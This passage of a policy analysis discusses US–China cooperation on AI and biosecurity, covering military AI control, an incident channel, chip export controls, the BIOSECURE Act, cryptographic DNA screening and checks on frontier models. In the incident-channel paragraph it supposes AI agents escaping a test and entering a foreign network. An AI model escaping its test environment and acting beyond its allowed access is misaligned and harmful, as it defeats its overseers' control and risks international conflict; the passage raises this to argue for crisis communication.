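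On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's account was less specific. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

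VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. The understanding would go further than President Biden and Xi did in 2024, when they affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But without a text, the two governments could disagree about what counts as a major military action. Neither seems to have published the results of the November dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

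The incident channel could be useful even without common safety rules. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese network, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation could reduce that danger, provided officials had agreed in advance who would answer and what they could disclose. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis comes.

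Military talks show how easily such a habit can break. The United States and China signed an agreement in 1998 to make encounters at sea and in the air safer. Meetings under it stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI channel would be most valuable during a similar dispute, so the two governments would need to agree to keep it open when other talks stop.

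### Chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting left the dispute unresolved. Xi has warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (quoted in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, The Business Times). Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in December that Washington wanted "strategic stability" and was not pursuing China's "strangulation" (*US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, The Korea Times, 2026).

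The export controls make it harder to verify any limit on training. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a developer has and how it uses them. Washington could use the same information about Chinese developers to judge how well the controls were working and where to tighten them. China therefore has a reason to keep its data centres closed, even though there may be a good case for the controls. Supporters can argue that they preserve an American lead, which gives the United States more time to make its own models safe.

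An agreement on DNA screening would avoid most of this problem because neither side would have to disclose its computing capacity.

### The BIOSECURE Act

Biotechnology has its own trade dispute. The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, restricts federal purchases from "biotechnology companies of concern". It also stops federal grant recipients from spending grant money on those companies' equipment or services. The White House budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish its first list, and the restrictions take effect later, after changes to procurement rules.

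The BIOSECURE Act could weaken trade as a way of spreading American screening rules. If the budget office lists a Chinese supplier, the supplier cannot regain access to federally funded laboratories by screening well, so it loses one commercial reason to seek NIST certification. The act also covers companies that the Pentagon has named as Chinese military companies. These include companies in the BGI group, one of which belongs to the industry's screening consortium.

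The act addresses different risks, including foreign access to Americans' genetic data and dependence on Chinese suppliers, so a screening certificate would not resolve its supporters' concerns. The government could still let listed suppliers take NIST's screening tests and publish the results. Customers outside the federal system could then choose a supplier that had passed.

### Secret lists and checks that reveal little

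A shared list of dangerous sequences would help suppliers, but it could also help someone choose what to make. Governments may not want to show each other which sequences worry them, and customers want to keep their designs confidential.

Cryptography can reduce both problems. SecureDNA, a free screening system that researchers in the United States, Europe and China helped develop, converts pieces of an order into scrambled codes and compares them with a database scrambled in the same way. The supplier learns whether there is a match without receiving the list, and the database operators do not see the order in readable form. Governments would still have to trust whoever chose the entries. Alternatively, each government could keep its own confidential list and compare only how well its screeners performed against the others' on a common test set of harmless sequences that stand in for dangerous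 ones.

Frontier AI is easiest to check after release. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, as the US government did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This makes models from Chinese developers that publish their weights easier for foreigners to examine than models from American companies that do not. Testing a closed model through its public service does not show what an unfiltered internal version can do. For internal models, each government would probably have to rely on the other's evaluators.

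### Which route suits each problem

The best route for DNA screening is for each jurisdiction to pass its own mandate that cites a common standard. China would not need a treaty to begin. ISO's proposed guidance on screening could supply the technical requirements, and test orders could show whether suppliers follow them. Once the results had built some trust, the jurisdictions could recognise one another's certificates.

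ChinaTalk argues that China has strong reasons to require screening of DNA orders. Its leaders do not want another pandemic to start there, and its existing identity checks could make it easier to verify customers. Screening should also do little to slow Chinese biotechnology, because ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. These are good arguments, but most also applied before 2026, and China still has no mandatory national screening. Its government may need a further push, such as foreign customers insisting on screening or the subject being included in the US–China dialogue. The two governments' September statements on that dialogue do not mention DNA.

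Research oversight depends more on national law, since each country can reduce its own accidents without the others. But American and Chinese institutions have cooperated on voluntary guidance. In 2021 Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which set out principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Governments could build on these by sharing examples of high-risk experiments and reports on accidents. The World Health Organization would be a natural host for this work, but the United States left it in January 2026, so more of the work may have to happen through scientific academies or the Biological Weapons Convention.

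Different pairs of governments need different routes to agreement on frontier AI. The EU and the United States could start by accepting the same test data while still making their own release decisions. The United States and China could define the incidents their channel covers, exchange testing methods and separately publish evaluations of their models. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, favours this kind of cooperation in specific domains over a comprehensive agreement on principles.

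Such steps would not restrain a government that believed it could gain a decisive advantage by secretly training a more dangerous model. Restraining it would require a binding agreement with intrusive checks, and neither the United States nor China has offered the access necessary for those checks.
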